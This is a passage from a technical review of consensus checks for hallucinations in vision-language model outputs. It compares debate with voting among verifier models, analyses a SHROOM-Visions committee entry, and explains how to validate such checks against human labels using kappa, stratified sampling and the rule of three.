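Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than the same agreement among separate votes, because the verifiers have influenced one another. Suppose the three verifiers also have a false alarm rate of 10%, and 10% of claims are hallucinated. The value of three flags then depends on how they came about:

| Origin of the three flags | Hallucinated claims with three flags | Correct claims with three flags | Probability of hallucination |
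|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate judgements | 51.2% | 0.1% | 98% |
| The minority adopted the majority's view | 89.6% | 2.8% | 78% |
| All adopted one verifier's view | 80% | 10% | 47% |

In the second row, discussion produces the same decisions as a majority vote but makes two-to-one splits look unanimous. This makes a unanimous pass less reliable. A claim that all three verifiers pass separately has about a 0.1% chance of being hallucinated, but if the minority always adopts the majority's view, a claim that all three pass after discussion has a 1.2% chance.

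### Comparing evidence as well as answers

Checking whether the VLMs point to the same evidence might help to distinguish well-founded agreement from coincidence. Wang and colleagues tested this on 300 questions about fine visual details, using the VLMs' separate answers and boxes. When all three gave the same answer and their boxes matched, they were right on 92 of 107 questions (86%). When they gave the same answer but their boxes didn't match, they were right on 66 of 85 (78%). With groups this small, the gap could be due to chance. Even when the boxes matched, the shared answer was wrong on about one question in seven, so three VLMs can look at the same region and misread it in the same way.

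The full EAGLE protocol averaged 72.7% on six sets of image questions. A text-only debate among the same VLMs, decided by a vote, averaged 69.6% and used slightly more model calls (4.3 per question, compared with 4.1). On WhatsUp, which tests spatial relations, EAGLE scored 99.2% and the debate scored 96.4%. On V\*Bench, which tests small details, EAGLE scored 33.0%, slightly below the 33.5% that its best member, GLM-4.6V, scored alone.

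The boxes seem to matter, since replacing them with textual descriptions lowered the average on four of the benchmarks from 80.7% to 77.5%. These figures measure the accuracy of answers, not the detection of hallucinated claims. The main comparison also omits a plain vote among the three VLMs' first answers, so it can't show how much of the improvement over a single model came from discussion.

*AIM* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) lets debaters exchange image regions as well as text. On GQA, accuracy was 68.9% when they exchanged only text and 77.6% when they exchanged both. Exchanging both also used fewer tokens. Sharing a region's coordinates without its contents substantially lowered accuracy.

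This study also measured hallucination using FaithScore, the share of an answer's facts that the image supports. Adding image regions raised the score from 0.61 to 0.71 on GQA and by 0.05 to 0.13 on the three other image benchmarks. Fan and colleagues caution that FaithScore penalises correct inferences that the image doesn't directly show. They compared forms of debate with each other and didn't include a plain-voting baseline.

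### Debating only the disagreements

In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two VLMs debate only the questions they disagree on. Each defends its own answer over two rounds. A language model that can't see the image then reads their arguments and their descriptions of the image, and chooses an answer.

They compared this with consultancy, in which one VLM defends its answer while the judge questions it. The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions involving each VLM:

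| VLM | Its original answers | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The large gains for the weaker VLMs come partly from the judge choosing their opponents' answers. For Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model, debate gained 5.5 points over trusting its original answers, but only 0.6 over consultancy. The judge's accuracy also fell for some pairs of models with very unequal ability, such as Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-7B-O on MME, a set of yes/no questions.

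In consultancy, most of the VLMs convinced the judge more often than they were right. In debate, the rate at which they convinced the judge was closer to their accuracy, which supports giving a judge both sides. But a judge without the image can't check whether the object in the woman's hand has print on it. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can mislead the judge.

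Their main results don't include a plain-voting baseline. When two VLMs disagree, the vote is tied, so the natural comparison would be a third VLM with the deciding vote. That would take one more call, whereas the debate adds four arguments and a verdict to the descriptions. If both VLMs accept the umbrella at the outset, no debate takes place.

### Debate and voting at similar cost

*M3MAD-Bench* comes closest to a fair comparison with voting. It tests debate on seven sets of text questions and six sets of image questions, using up to 500 questions from each. In the standard debate, three copies of a model answer over two rounds, which takes about six calls. In the voting baseline, one model answers five times and the majority wins. Debate still uses more tokens because each copy reads the others' responses.

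| Model | MME: one direct answer | MME: vote of five | MME: debate | Six image sets: vote of five | Six image sets: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4% | 76.8% | 72.4% | 44.2% | 47.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 40.2% | 29.2% | 45.0% | 16.8% | 22.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 85.0% | 86.0% | 85.2% | 46.4% | 50.9% |
| InternVL3-14B | 76.8% | 82.6% | 82.2% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.6% | 63.2% | 71.2% | 39.9% | 43.7% |

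On MME, the set most like claim checking, voting beat debate for three of the five models, though two of those leads were under 1 point. Debate had a higher average than voting across all six sets for every model, by 2 to 5 points. Much of that lead comes from a set of pathology questions on which the voting baseline did badly, probably because it reasoned step by step before answering. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on these questions from 45.4% to 26.0% even when the model gave only one answer. Without the pathology set, debate's lead shrinks to between 0.9 and 4.3 points.

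The size of the lead is also hard to reproduce. On the pathology questions, Li and colleagues report 52.0% for debate with InternVL3-8B, while Nguyen and colleagues, using the same benchmark and debate method, report 37.4%. In the second study, a single direct answer from the same model scored slightly higher on average than debate (49.7% versus 48.9%).

Both comparisons use copies of one model, so they don't show whether debate beats a vote among different VLMs. Li and colleagues did test debate among different models. These mixed groups averaged 61.9% on three image sets, compared with 62.6% for debate among copies of the best model.

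Other changes to the debate gave mixed results. Extra rounds didn't reliably help. Increasing the number of debaters from two to six raised accuracy on visual mathematics questions from 66.6% to 70.2%, but five debaters scored only 66.4%, so the trend is weak. Assigning one model to contradict the other often hurt accuracy. It reduced InternVL3-8B's accuracy on MME to 50.2%, about what guessing would achieve on yes/no questions.

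For hallucination, the nearest comparison using a similar amount of computation is in the driving study by Long and colleagues. Three VLMs each captioned a scene. Each then received all three captions and the image, looked for objects the others hadn't mentioned and for other conflicts, and revised its own caption. In a second round, the VLMs checked their revisions and aligned them with the emerging consensus. They generated nine captions per scene, compared with ten for the study's own selection method.

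| Captions from | Hallucination-free alone | Hallucination-free after debate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 71% | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 81% |

Selection reached 87%. The paper reports smaller gains for debate, 4 points for DeepSeek and 8 for Qwen, because it compares the debated captions with captions that selection had already improved. Debate clearly helped the two weaker captioners. But telling a model to look for objects that the other captions don't mention encourages it to drop those objects, so debate may reward vagueness, as selection does. Selection also differs from plain voting, and the study doesn't measure how well debate flags individual claims.

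### Using discussion in a consensus check

Discussion is safest as a second stage, after the system has recorded each verifier's separate judgement. A vote threshold or scoring formula that assumes independent errors should use those first judgements. The system can treat the outcome of the discussion as one more piece of evidence, with its own error rates estimated on labelled claims. If two verifiers flagged a claim before the discussion and none did afterwards, a person can see the change in the record and check why.

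It also makes sense to discuss only the claims on which the verifiers split. The three verifiers in the example would split on about 29% of claims, so one round of revision would raise the average number of calls per claim from 3 to 3.9, compared with 6 if they discussed every claim. In EAGLE, putting every question through the full process lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 80.7% to 79.2%, apparently because some models revised answers that were already correct. More than one round of revision also reduced accuracy.

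During that round, each verifier should receive the image again, along with the other verifiers' written reasons and the image regions they based their judgements on. For "holding an umbrella", the region would be a crop showing the woman's hand and the object in it. No verifier should have to argue for a judgement it didn't make.

Revising three judgements takes at least as many calls as adding three new verifiers. None of these studies compares the two options on the same labelled claims, so anyone building a check would have to run that comparison before choosing discussion over a larger vote.

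## A committee tested on human-labelled errors

A team called Vroom-Vroom submitted one of the two strongest entries in SHROOM-Visions, the span-marking competition held between May and July 2026. Its committee of five VLMs voted on every character of an answer, so the entry provides a complete example of a consensus check, from the verifiers' first marks to the final score.

### The annotated answers

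The competition used the SHEEP dataset, which has 20,000 items split equally among Chinese, English, French and Italian. Each item has an image, a question and an answer. Mickus and colleagues took the images and questions from two collections that tend to provoke errors. Some questions have false premises, and some images show unusual objects, such as a three-legged cat.

Five open VLMs wrote 18,400 of the answers. Mickus and colleagues picked half of these at random and used Gemma 3 to preselect the other half, to include more answers with miscounting or misread text. People produced the other 1,600 by writing 400 answers with deliberate errors, then correcting machine translations of them into the other three languages. The teams trained their systems on about 15,200 model-written answers. The hidden test set of about 4,800 answers included all the human-written ones.

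Three annotators marked each answer, using the five classes from invention to "other". For each character, SHEEP records the share of annotators who marked it, which is usually 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In one French item, the answer describes a black sheep grazing. All three annotators marked the words for "black sheep" but disagreed about the rest. One marked four separate phrases, another two longer stretches, and the third the entire answer.

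This kind of disagreement is the norm in SHEEP. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) report that 80% to 86% of the hallucinated characters, depending on the language, were marked by only one annotator. Some annotators marked correct details that accompanied a false one, and some marked correct but unverifiable statements about where a photograph was taken.

### Three scores

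The competition scored each answer in three ways and averaged the results:

- Overlap (intersection over union) is the number of characters that both the system and at least one annotator marked, divided by the number that either marked.
- Correlation measures whether the system gave higher confidence to the characters that more annotators marked.
- Labelled correlation does the same for each error class separately, so a system also has to name the error correctly.

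Overlap gives more weight to long errors. In the sentence about the woman and the bicycle, the hallucinated spans are "blue" (4 characters), "holding an umbrella" (19) and "right" (5). A system that finds only the umbrella error has an overlap of 19/28, or 0.68, while one that finds only the other two has an overlap of 9/28, or 0.32.

The correlation is Spearman's, which depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving every value would leave it unchanged. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean that a confidence of 0.5 corresponds to an even chance of hallucination.

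When an answer has no marked errors, a system scores 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything.

### From five judges to one word

Four of the committee's five verifiers, which the team calls judges, are fine-tuned versions of Gemma 4, Mistral Small, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.6. The team trained them on different samples of the SHEEP data to make their errors less alike. The fifth judge is Gemma 4 without this training. Its prompt instead contains six annotated examples with similar images, questions and answers. The five judges come from only three developers.

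Each judge receives the image, the question and the answer, and copies the answer with tags around any hallucinated text. Each tag gives an error class and a confidence of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is the judge's estimate of the share of the three annotators who would mark the text. The judges are prompted to mark doubtful text with the lowest confidence instead of leaving it unmarked.

A similar method already existed for text. *Swushroomsia at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a system that merged several language models' annotations into probabilities.

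Suppose the judges mark the blue coat as follows:

| Judge | Marked text | Confidence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, fine-tuned | blue | 1 | Mischaracterization |
| Gemma 4, with examples | blue | 2/3 | Mischaracterization |
| Mistral Small | blue coat | 2/3 | Mischaracterization |
| Qwen3-VL | in a blue coat | 1/3 | Invention |
| Qwen3.6 | Nothing | 0 | – |

No three judges chose the same span, but the committee can still compare them character by character. For each character c, it calculates

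confidence(c) = (1/N) Σⱼ pⱼ(c)

where N is the number of judges and pⱼ(c) is judge j's confidence, or 0 if that judge didn't mark the character. Each letter of "blue" gets (1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0)/5, or 0.53. The letters of "coat" get (2/3 + 1/3)/5, or 0.20, and "in a" gets 0.07.

The sum is divided by five, the total number of judges, even if some marked nothing. Dividing by the number of flags instead would give a character that only one judge marked at 2/3 the same confidence as a character that all five marked at 2/3.

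The committee then drops every character with fewer than two flags, so it keeps "blue coat" and drops "in a". The class with the largest total confidence becomes the label. "Blue" is therefore labelled a mischaracterization, which has a total of 2.33, compared with 0.33 for invention.

Whether "coat" should be kept depends on what the annotators mark. If all three annotators mark "blue" and one also marks "coat", the two-vote rule matches the annotated text exactly, while a three-vote rule would keep only "blue" and score an overlap of 4/9. If no annotator marks "coat", the three-vote rule matches exactly and the two-vote rule scores 4/9.

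### Scores by threshold and error class

The team compared thresholds on training answers that it had set aside. The table gives the averages over the four languages, along with those of the fine-tuned Gemma 4, the best single judge on average:

| Rule | Correlation | Labelled correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 4 alone | 0.474 | 0.410 | 0.426 |
| At least 1 of 5 | 0.468 | 0.360 | 0.411 |
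| At least 2 of 5 | 0.505 | 0.419 | 0.449 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.487 | 0.419 | 0.428 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.451 | 0.403 | 0.396 |

The vote threshold mattered about as much as having a committee. The committee scored slightly below Gemma 4 alone when it accepted every judge's marks, and also when it required four votes. With a threshold of two votes, its correlation was about 0.03 higher than its best member's, but this meant running five large models.

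The team had chosen the two-vote rule on these answers, so the hidden test set was a fairer trial. On that set, the committee's correlation averaged 0.573 with two votes and 0.537 with three, and two votes did better in every language and on every score. The two-vote committee ranked first in French, Italian and Chinese and second in English on both correlation scores.

The results varied a lot by error class. This table uses the set-aside answers again, and "best judge" means whichever single judge scored highest in that class:

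| Class | Correlation: committee | Correlation: best judge | Overlap: committee | Overlap: best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 0.397 | 0.338 | 0.199 | 0.203 |
| Mischaracterization | 0.363 | 0.329 | 0.168 | 0.145 |
| Text misreading | 0.550 | 0.534 | 0.404 | 0.406 |
| Miscounting | 0.441 | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.342 |
| Other | 0.296 | 0.273 | 0.086 | 0.109 |

The committee had the highest correlation in every class, but a single judge had a higher overlap in four of the five. The differences for invention and text misreading were negligible. The judge with the highest overlap also varied by class. The fine-tuned Gemma 4 led for text and counts, and Mistral Small led for "other", although it was the weakest judge on several other measures. Choosing the best judge for each class would have required labelled answers.

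Part of the gain in correlation probably comes from averaging itself. One judge can give only three confidence values (besides 0), while averaging five judges gives a much finer scale. Averaging doesn't help with overlap, which ignores confidence.

Text misreading and miscounting may score well because the error is often a single word or number, so people and models mark the same characters. Vázquez and colleagues report the same pattern across the competition, where the best F1 scores of any English entry were 0.60 for miscounting and 0.52 for text misreading, but 0.34 for mischaracterization and 0.32 for invention. SHEEP has no class for relation errors, so none of these figures shows them separately.

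Ehsan and colleagues also trained small detectors, called probes, on the internal states of two Qwen3-VL models. The probes matched individual judges on overlap and needed only one pass through a model. Adding them to the committee didn't improve its scores, because they made many of the same errors as the judges.

### Why two votes were enough

In the earlier calculation with five independent verifiers, three votes gave much better precision than two. That calculation assumed that each claim was either true or false. In SHEEP, most hallucinated characters were marked by only one of three annotators, and overlap counts each of these characters as fully hallucinated.

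Suppose each of five judges behaves like another annotator and independently has a 1/3 chance of flagging a character that one in three annotators would mark. At least two judges would flag the character 54% of the time, and at least three would 21% of the time. A majority rule would therefore miss most such characters. Requiring only one vote would catch 87% of them, but would also keep every false alarm raised by a single judge.

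The judges' flags do follow the annotators' marks:

| Judges flagging the character | Average number of annotators marking it | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 633,649 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 86,999 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 19,838 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 9,171 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 5,968 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 5,260 |

Ehsan and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement among different models reflects disagreement among people. That may be right, but both models and people would be more likely to mark obvious errors in any case. Four of the judges had also learned what confidence to give from the annotators' marks.

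The average in the first row is only 0.11 marks per character, but over 633,649 characters that comes to about 69,000 marks, or 45% of all the marks that annotators made. Characters with at least two flags account for only 30% of the marks, and those with at least three for 20%. So the committee missed most of the text that annotators objected to, even under the more lenient two-flag rule.

Many of the missed characters may belong to a few very bad answers, since the worst tenth of the answers contain more than half of all hallucinated characters. The team also excluded answers with spans longer than 100 characters from its training data, so the judges had little chance to learn that annotators sometimes mark a whole paragraph. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that long, fluent hallucinations may fall below the threshold if several judges don't detect them confidently.

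### Other entries that combined judgements

TÜRKSAT won the English contest with a correlation of 0.553, compared with 0.533 for Vroom-Vroom. TÜRKSAT's early systems were also committees of VLM judges that gave each character a probability. Later versions trained Qwen classifiers on the judges' output, then combined several of them with a separate threshold for each language. Vázquez and colleagues describe the entries as one family of systems, so the win can't be credited to the judges' votes alone. Training classifiers this way is attractive in practice because a trained classifier can mark an answer without running the whole committee.

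A team called Medusa scored about as well as the committee in English with a single model. It fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, ran it several times on each answer and used the results to give each character a probability. Its correlation was 0.527, 0.006 below the committee's, and its overlap was slightly higher (0.455 against 0.449). Another team, SmurfCat, fine-tuned the same model and reached a correlation of 0.460. SmurfCat's model output a confidence for each span instead, so Medusa's repeated sampling may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also trained their models differently.

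This is a surprisingly good result for self-consistency, which can't detect an error that a model repeats every time. Fine-tuning may have removed some of those errors before the sampling began. The result also suggests that using different models contributed less to Vroom-Vroom's score than the finer confidence scale and the labelled training data. A direct test would compare the committee with five samples from its best judge, but Ehsan and colleagues don't report one.

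*SKstars at SHROOM-Visions* (Athar, Ahsan and Jung, 2026) describes a pair of models from one family. The larger, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had no special training, and the smaller, a 7B version, was fine-tuned on SHEEP. When each model was used on its own, the large one assigned full confidence to 98.8% of its spans, while the small one assigned the lowest confidence value to 93.9%.

The system kept every span from the large model and discarded those that only the small one had found. In the example, it would miss the error if only the small model marked "blue", and it would keep the false alarm if only the large model marked the bicycle. Agreement between the models affected only a span's confidence, which rose from 0.33 to 0.67 if their spans overlapped enough.

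SKstars's own paper ranks it 15th in English on labelled correlation and 18th on the other two scores, while the organisers' tables place it one or two places higher. Each model had an overlap of about 0.51 on 50 development answers, but the combined system scored only 0.315 on the test. The low rank doesn't prove that combining two models from one family works badly, because the rule for combining them discarded much of what the second model could contribute.

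Abebe and Moslem (2026), in *SpanCalib-VLM*, also divide the work between two models, but of different kinds. A fine-tuned VLM proposes spans, and a smaller classifier that reads both the text and the image assigns their confidence, to correct the VLM's overconfidence. They report a correlation of 0.41 and an overlap of 0.39 in English, whereas the official results are 0.32 and 0.26. They also report an overlap of 0.91 on answers without errors. Under the competition's rule, this means the system left 91% of those answers unmarked and wrongly marked the other 9%.

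### How certain the ranking is

Vázquez and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the ranking by resampling the test answers 25,000 times. For English correlation, the 95% interval for rank is 1st to 10th for both TÜRKSAT and Vroom-Vroom, and 1st to 13th for Medusa. Vroom-Vroom's lead is clearest in Chinese, where its interval is 1st to 5th.

These intervals look too wide for a test of this size. A baseline that marks nothing scores 0.155 in English, because 15.5% of the answers have no marked errors. With 1,201 independent answers, the 95% interval for that score would be about 13% to 18%. The published interval is 3% to 30%, roughly what you would get from samples of 30 answers. The ranking may therefore be more stable than the intervals suggest, but the 0.006 gap between Vroom-Vroom and Medusa could easily be due to chance.

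### Human-written and model-written errors

The overall scores combine the three kinds of test answer, and the order of the entries depends on which kind one looks at. These are the English correlations:

| Entry | All answers | Human-written | Model-written, random | Model-written, preselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT | 0.553 | 0.646 | 0.492 | 0.522 |
| Vroom-Vroom | 0.533 | 0.684 | 0.440 | 0.474 |
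| Medusa | 0.527 | 0.626 | 0.462 | 0.491 |
| L1cache (text only) | 0.373 | 0.297 | 0.436 | 0.389 |
| SKstars | 0.364 | 0.472 | 0.323 | 0.299 |
| Marking nothing | 0.155 | 0.013 | 0.296 | 0.162 |

Vroom-Vroom, the committee, beat Medusa, a single model sampled repeatedly, only on the human-written answers. Medusa did slightly better on both sets of model-written answers. The committee also scored lower on random answers than on human-written ones in the other three languages: 0.537 against 0.678 in French, 0.535 against 0.624 in Italian and 0.599 against 0.691 in Chinese.

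Human-written errors are probably easier to detect because the writers inserted them deliberately and kept to one type per answer. Annotators also agreed most on these errors and least on the random answers. The random answers better represent a VLM's ordinary output, although they too come from images and questions that tend to provoke errors.

The scoring hides part of the gap because a system gets full marks for leaving an answer unmarked when annotators found no errors in it. This was true of 29.6% of the random English answers. Vroom-Vroom's average correlation on the rest was between about 0.20, if it left all the error-free answers unmarked, and about 0.63, if it wrongly marked errors in all of them. For human-written answers, nearly all of which contain errors, the same calculation gives 0.68 to 0.69.

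The rule also affects the choice of threshold. Raising the threshold from two votes to three leaves more answers unmarked. An unmarked answer gets a full score if it has no errors and zero if it has any. Human-written answers almost always contain errors, and they make up a third of the test set but none of the training data. This may be why two votes outscored three by 0.02 on the set-aside answers and by 0.04 in the test. Across all entries, systems left 35% of answers unmarked, while annotators left 19%.

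The most awkward comparison for the committee is with L1cache, which reads the text but never receives the image. On random English answers, L1cache's correlation was 0.436, almost the same as the committee's 0.440. The committee was better on overlap (0.388 against 0.314) and far better on human-written answers. But a detector can evidently learn to predict much of where annotators will find errors from the wording of a model's answer, without checking the image.

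Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko (2026), in *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions*, tested how much their single-model detector relied on the image. On 202 English answers, the overlap was 0.42 with the right image, 0.30 with no image and 0.18 with an image from another item. Marking nothing would have scored 0.21. The detector clearly relied on the image, though it could still find some errors from the text alone. Ehsan and colleagues report no such test for the committee, so it is unclear how many of its unanimous votes depend on the image.

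## Validating a consensus check before relying on it

A committee of VLMs can do well in a competition and still do badly on someone else's photographs. Its error rates depend on the images, the model that wrote the answers and the types of claim. To find out whether agreement tracks the truth on a particular set of images, someone has to compare the votes with people's judgements of those images:

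1. Draw a random sample of the images that the check will handle, have the VLM describe them, and run the whole check, including the extraction of claims.
2. Have people label some of the claims as hallucinated, correct or impossible to judge, without seeing the votes.
3. Use some of the labels to choose the vote threshold and the rest to measure the check's rates.
4. Compare the check with its best single verifier at the same cost.
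5. Repeat the test when a model or the kind of image changes.

At least two people should label part of the sample independently. In SHEEP, only one of three annotators marked most of the hallucinated text, and no check can agree closely with all the annotators when they disagree that much with each other.

### Cohen's kappa

The share of claims on which a check and a person agree can be misleading when hallucinations are rare. Suppose both judge the same 1,000 claims:

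| | Person: hallucinated | Person: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Check passes | 40 | 890 | 930 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The check and the person agreed on 900 claims, or 90%. But the check found only 10 of the 50 hallucinations, and 60 of its 70 flags were wrong. A check that never flagged anything would have agreed with the person 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

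κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two made their judgements independently but kept their own flagging rates. The check flags 7% of claims and the person 5%, so pₑ is 0.07 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.95, or 0.887. That makes kappa 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Kappa depends on how common hallucinations are. A verifier with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a kappa of 0.70 if half the claims are hallucinated, but 0.39 if 5% are. A report should therefore include the four counts in the table so that readers can calculate the other rates.

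### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

In *Seeing Clearly without Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on 371 questions about satellite and aerial images. Three other models each judged whether an output contained a hallucination, based on the image, the question, a reference answer, and the tested model's reasoning and answer. The published hallucination rates are based on the judges' majority vote.

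The study measured each judge's agreement in three ways. This table gives kappa, with raw agreement in brackets:

| Judge | With the other two judges, where those two agreed | With the majority of all three | With people, on 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 (93%) | 0.90 (95%) | 0.89 (95%) |
| Qwen3-max | 0.81 (90%) | 0.86 (93%) | 0.50 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.57 (79%) | 0.62 (81%) | 0.32 (67%) |

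A judge's agreement with the majority is inflated because its own vote helps decide the majority. If three judges guessed at random, each would match the majority 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.5. Comparing a judge only with the other two avoids this, but it leaves out the answers those two disagreed on, which are probably the harder ones.

Only comparing the judges' verdicts with human labels tests whether the judges were right. Qwen3-max looked nearly as good as GPT-5.2 when compared with other judges, but it was wrong on a quarter of the answers people had labelled.

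The most important score for a consensus check is how often the majority verdict agrees with people. Liu and colleagues say they measured this, but they don't publish the result. The judges' individual scores only narrow it to a range. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 5 of the 100 answers, Qwen3-max on 25 and Gemini 3 Pro on 33. The majority is wrong only when at least two judges are, so its accuracy was between 70%, if their errors overlapped as much as possible, and 100%, if no two judges were ever wrong on the same answer. If their errors were independent, it would have been about 90%, lower than GPT-5.2's 95%.

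These 100 answers may also have been unusual. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max must have disagreed on at least 20 of them, since one made 5 errors and the other 25, but they disagreed on only about 12% of all the answers. (With three judges and two options, one of any two judges who disagree is always outvoted. GPT-5.2 was outvoted on about 5% of answers and Qwen3-max on about 7%, which gives the 12%.) The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro's kappa is wide, from roughly 0.13 to 0.51.

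### Why published figures differ so much

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) examined 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three judges (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2) decided whether the video's transcript, title and description supported each claim. All three agreed on 87.7% of the claims.

Much of that agreement arises because most claims were supported. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2 flagged 18.7% of claims and the other two flagged about 6% each. If the three had flagged claims independently, they would still all have agreed about 72% of the time, compared with the 85.0% observed. GPT-5.2 flagged more because it was stricter about exaggeration, which accounted for 60% to 66% of its flags. The audit's share of unsupported claims therefore depends heavily on which model judges them.

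Two people also labelled about 100 claims each. The judges agreed with them on 80% to 95% of claims, depending on the judge and the person. These figures aren't comparable with the 87.7%, because the researchers chose samples in which Gemini 3 Flash had flagged about half the claims, compared with about 5% of the full set.

The three judges also read the same transcript without seeing the video, so they could all agree that a claim was unsupported when the evidence for it was on the screen. When Gemini 3 Flash rechecked about 1,000 claims with access to the videos, the number it flagged fell by about a quarter.

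The lowest figure comes from a different kind of task. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) tested whether models respond to requests with the right kinds of output, such as images or audio. In 66.5% of 415 cases, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on whether a generated image was correct. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.28 by Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two raters' average flagging rate.

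In that test, a single judge decided whether an image fulfilled a request, so the result is weak evidence of how well a committee would detect false statements about a photograph. The judge also accepted an image only if it met every criterion on a list that the people never saw. Relaxing this requirement raised agreement across text, images, audio and video only from 70.8% to at most 73.2%. Patel and colleagues examined outputs that the judge had accepted and people had rejected, and found that most were edits that didn't stay true to the original image or video. The judge had received the originals, so it apparently failed to compare the edits with them properly.

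At the other extreme, *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to label hallucinations by comparing VLMs' answers with reference answers. GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three people on 97% of 200 examples. Checking an answer against a reference is much easier than checking it against an image, because the reference already contains what the judge would otherwise have to see.

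| Study | What the judge had to decide | Raw agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Kogilathota and colleagues | Whether an answer fits a reference answer | 97% |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Whether a video's text supports a claim | 80–95% |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether an aerial image supports an answer and its reasoning | 67–95% |
| Patel and colleagues | Whether a generated image fulfils a request | 66.5% |

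None of these percentages can stand in for a test on the images where a new check will be used.

### Which claims to label

To validate a consensus check, it is better to label a separate random sample of claims from each vote count, including the claims that every verifier passed, and then scale the results up to the full set of claims. Labelling only the flagged claims gives the check's precision but can't show how many hallucinations it missed. A simple random sample of all claims can show this, but it may contain very few claims with three or four flags, which are needed to choose the threshold.

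Suppose five verifiers judge 10,000 claims, and people label 800 of them:

| Flags | All claims | Labelled | Labelled as hallucinated | Estimated hallucinations in all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 300 | 3 | 80 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 100 | 5 | 60 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |

The full set contains an estimated 540 hallucinations. With a threshold of three flags, the check flags 300 of them and 100 correct claims, for a detection rate of 56% and a precision of 75%. If the labelled counts were not scaled up to the full set, the detection rate would appear to be 88%, because 240 of the 273 labelled hallucinations had at least three flags. The scaling matters most for claims with no flags, where each labelled hallucination represents about 27 in the full set.

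Each type of hallucination needs separate results, and rare types need extra labels. In tests by Kogilathota and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated on only 15 of 1,720 questions about relations (0.87%). Labelling a random 300 of those answers would turn up two or three hallucinations, far too few to estimate a detection rate. Their own detectors, which predict hallucinations from a model's internal states, had an average AUC of 0.71 for relations and 0.80 to 0.88 for the other types, a difference that a pooled score would have hidden.

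### The rule of three

Suppose instead that people find no hallucinations in the sample of 300 unflagged claims. The other 7,700 could still contain some. If the true rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 would contain no hallucinations about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). A higher rate would make this result even less likely, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

If people check n cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To lower the limit to 0.1%, people would have to label 3,000 claims and find no errors.

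Even a 1% rate can matter when the verifiers unanimously pass most claims. In this example, it would mean up to 80 missed hallucinations among the 8,000 claims, nearly as many as there are among the claims with four flags.

The same calculation shows that the video audit establishes little about missed errors. In the sample labelled by one of its annotators, Gemini 3 Flash had passed 50 claims, all correctly. By the rule of three, up to 6% of the claims it passed in the full set could still be unsupported. It passed about 95% of all claims, so the unsupported claims it missed could make up as much as 5.7% of the total. It flagged the other 5% or so, and roughly nine in ten of those were unsupported. Its detection rate on the full set could therefore be as low as 44%, although it caught every unsupported claim in the sample.

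The rule assumes the claims are independent. If ten claims come from each of 30 photographs, one blurred photograph may cause several errors at once. The formula for the effective number of verifiers also applies to these claims. With a correlation of 0.1 between claims about the same photograph, 300 claims provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.9%. Labelling one claim from each of 300 photographs avoids this problem.

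### Choosing the threshold on separate data

Trying several thresholds, prompts and sets of verifiers on the same labels and reporting only the best result overstates how well the check works. Suppose 20 versions of a check all have a true detection rate of 80%, and each is tested on 100 hallucinated claims. If their results varied independently, the best version would typically appear to detect about 87% by chance. The versions would usually share claims and verifiers, which reduces the overstatement but doesn't remove it.

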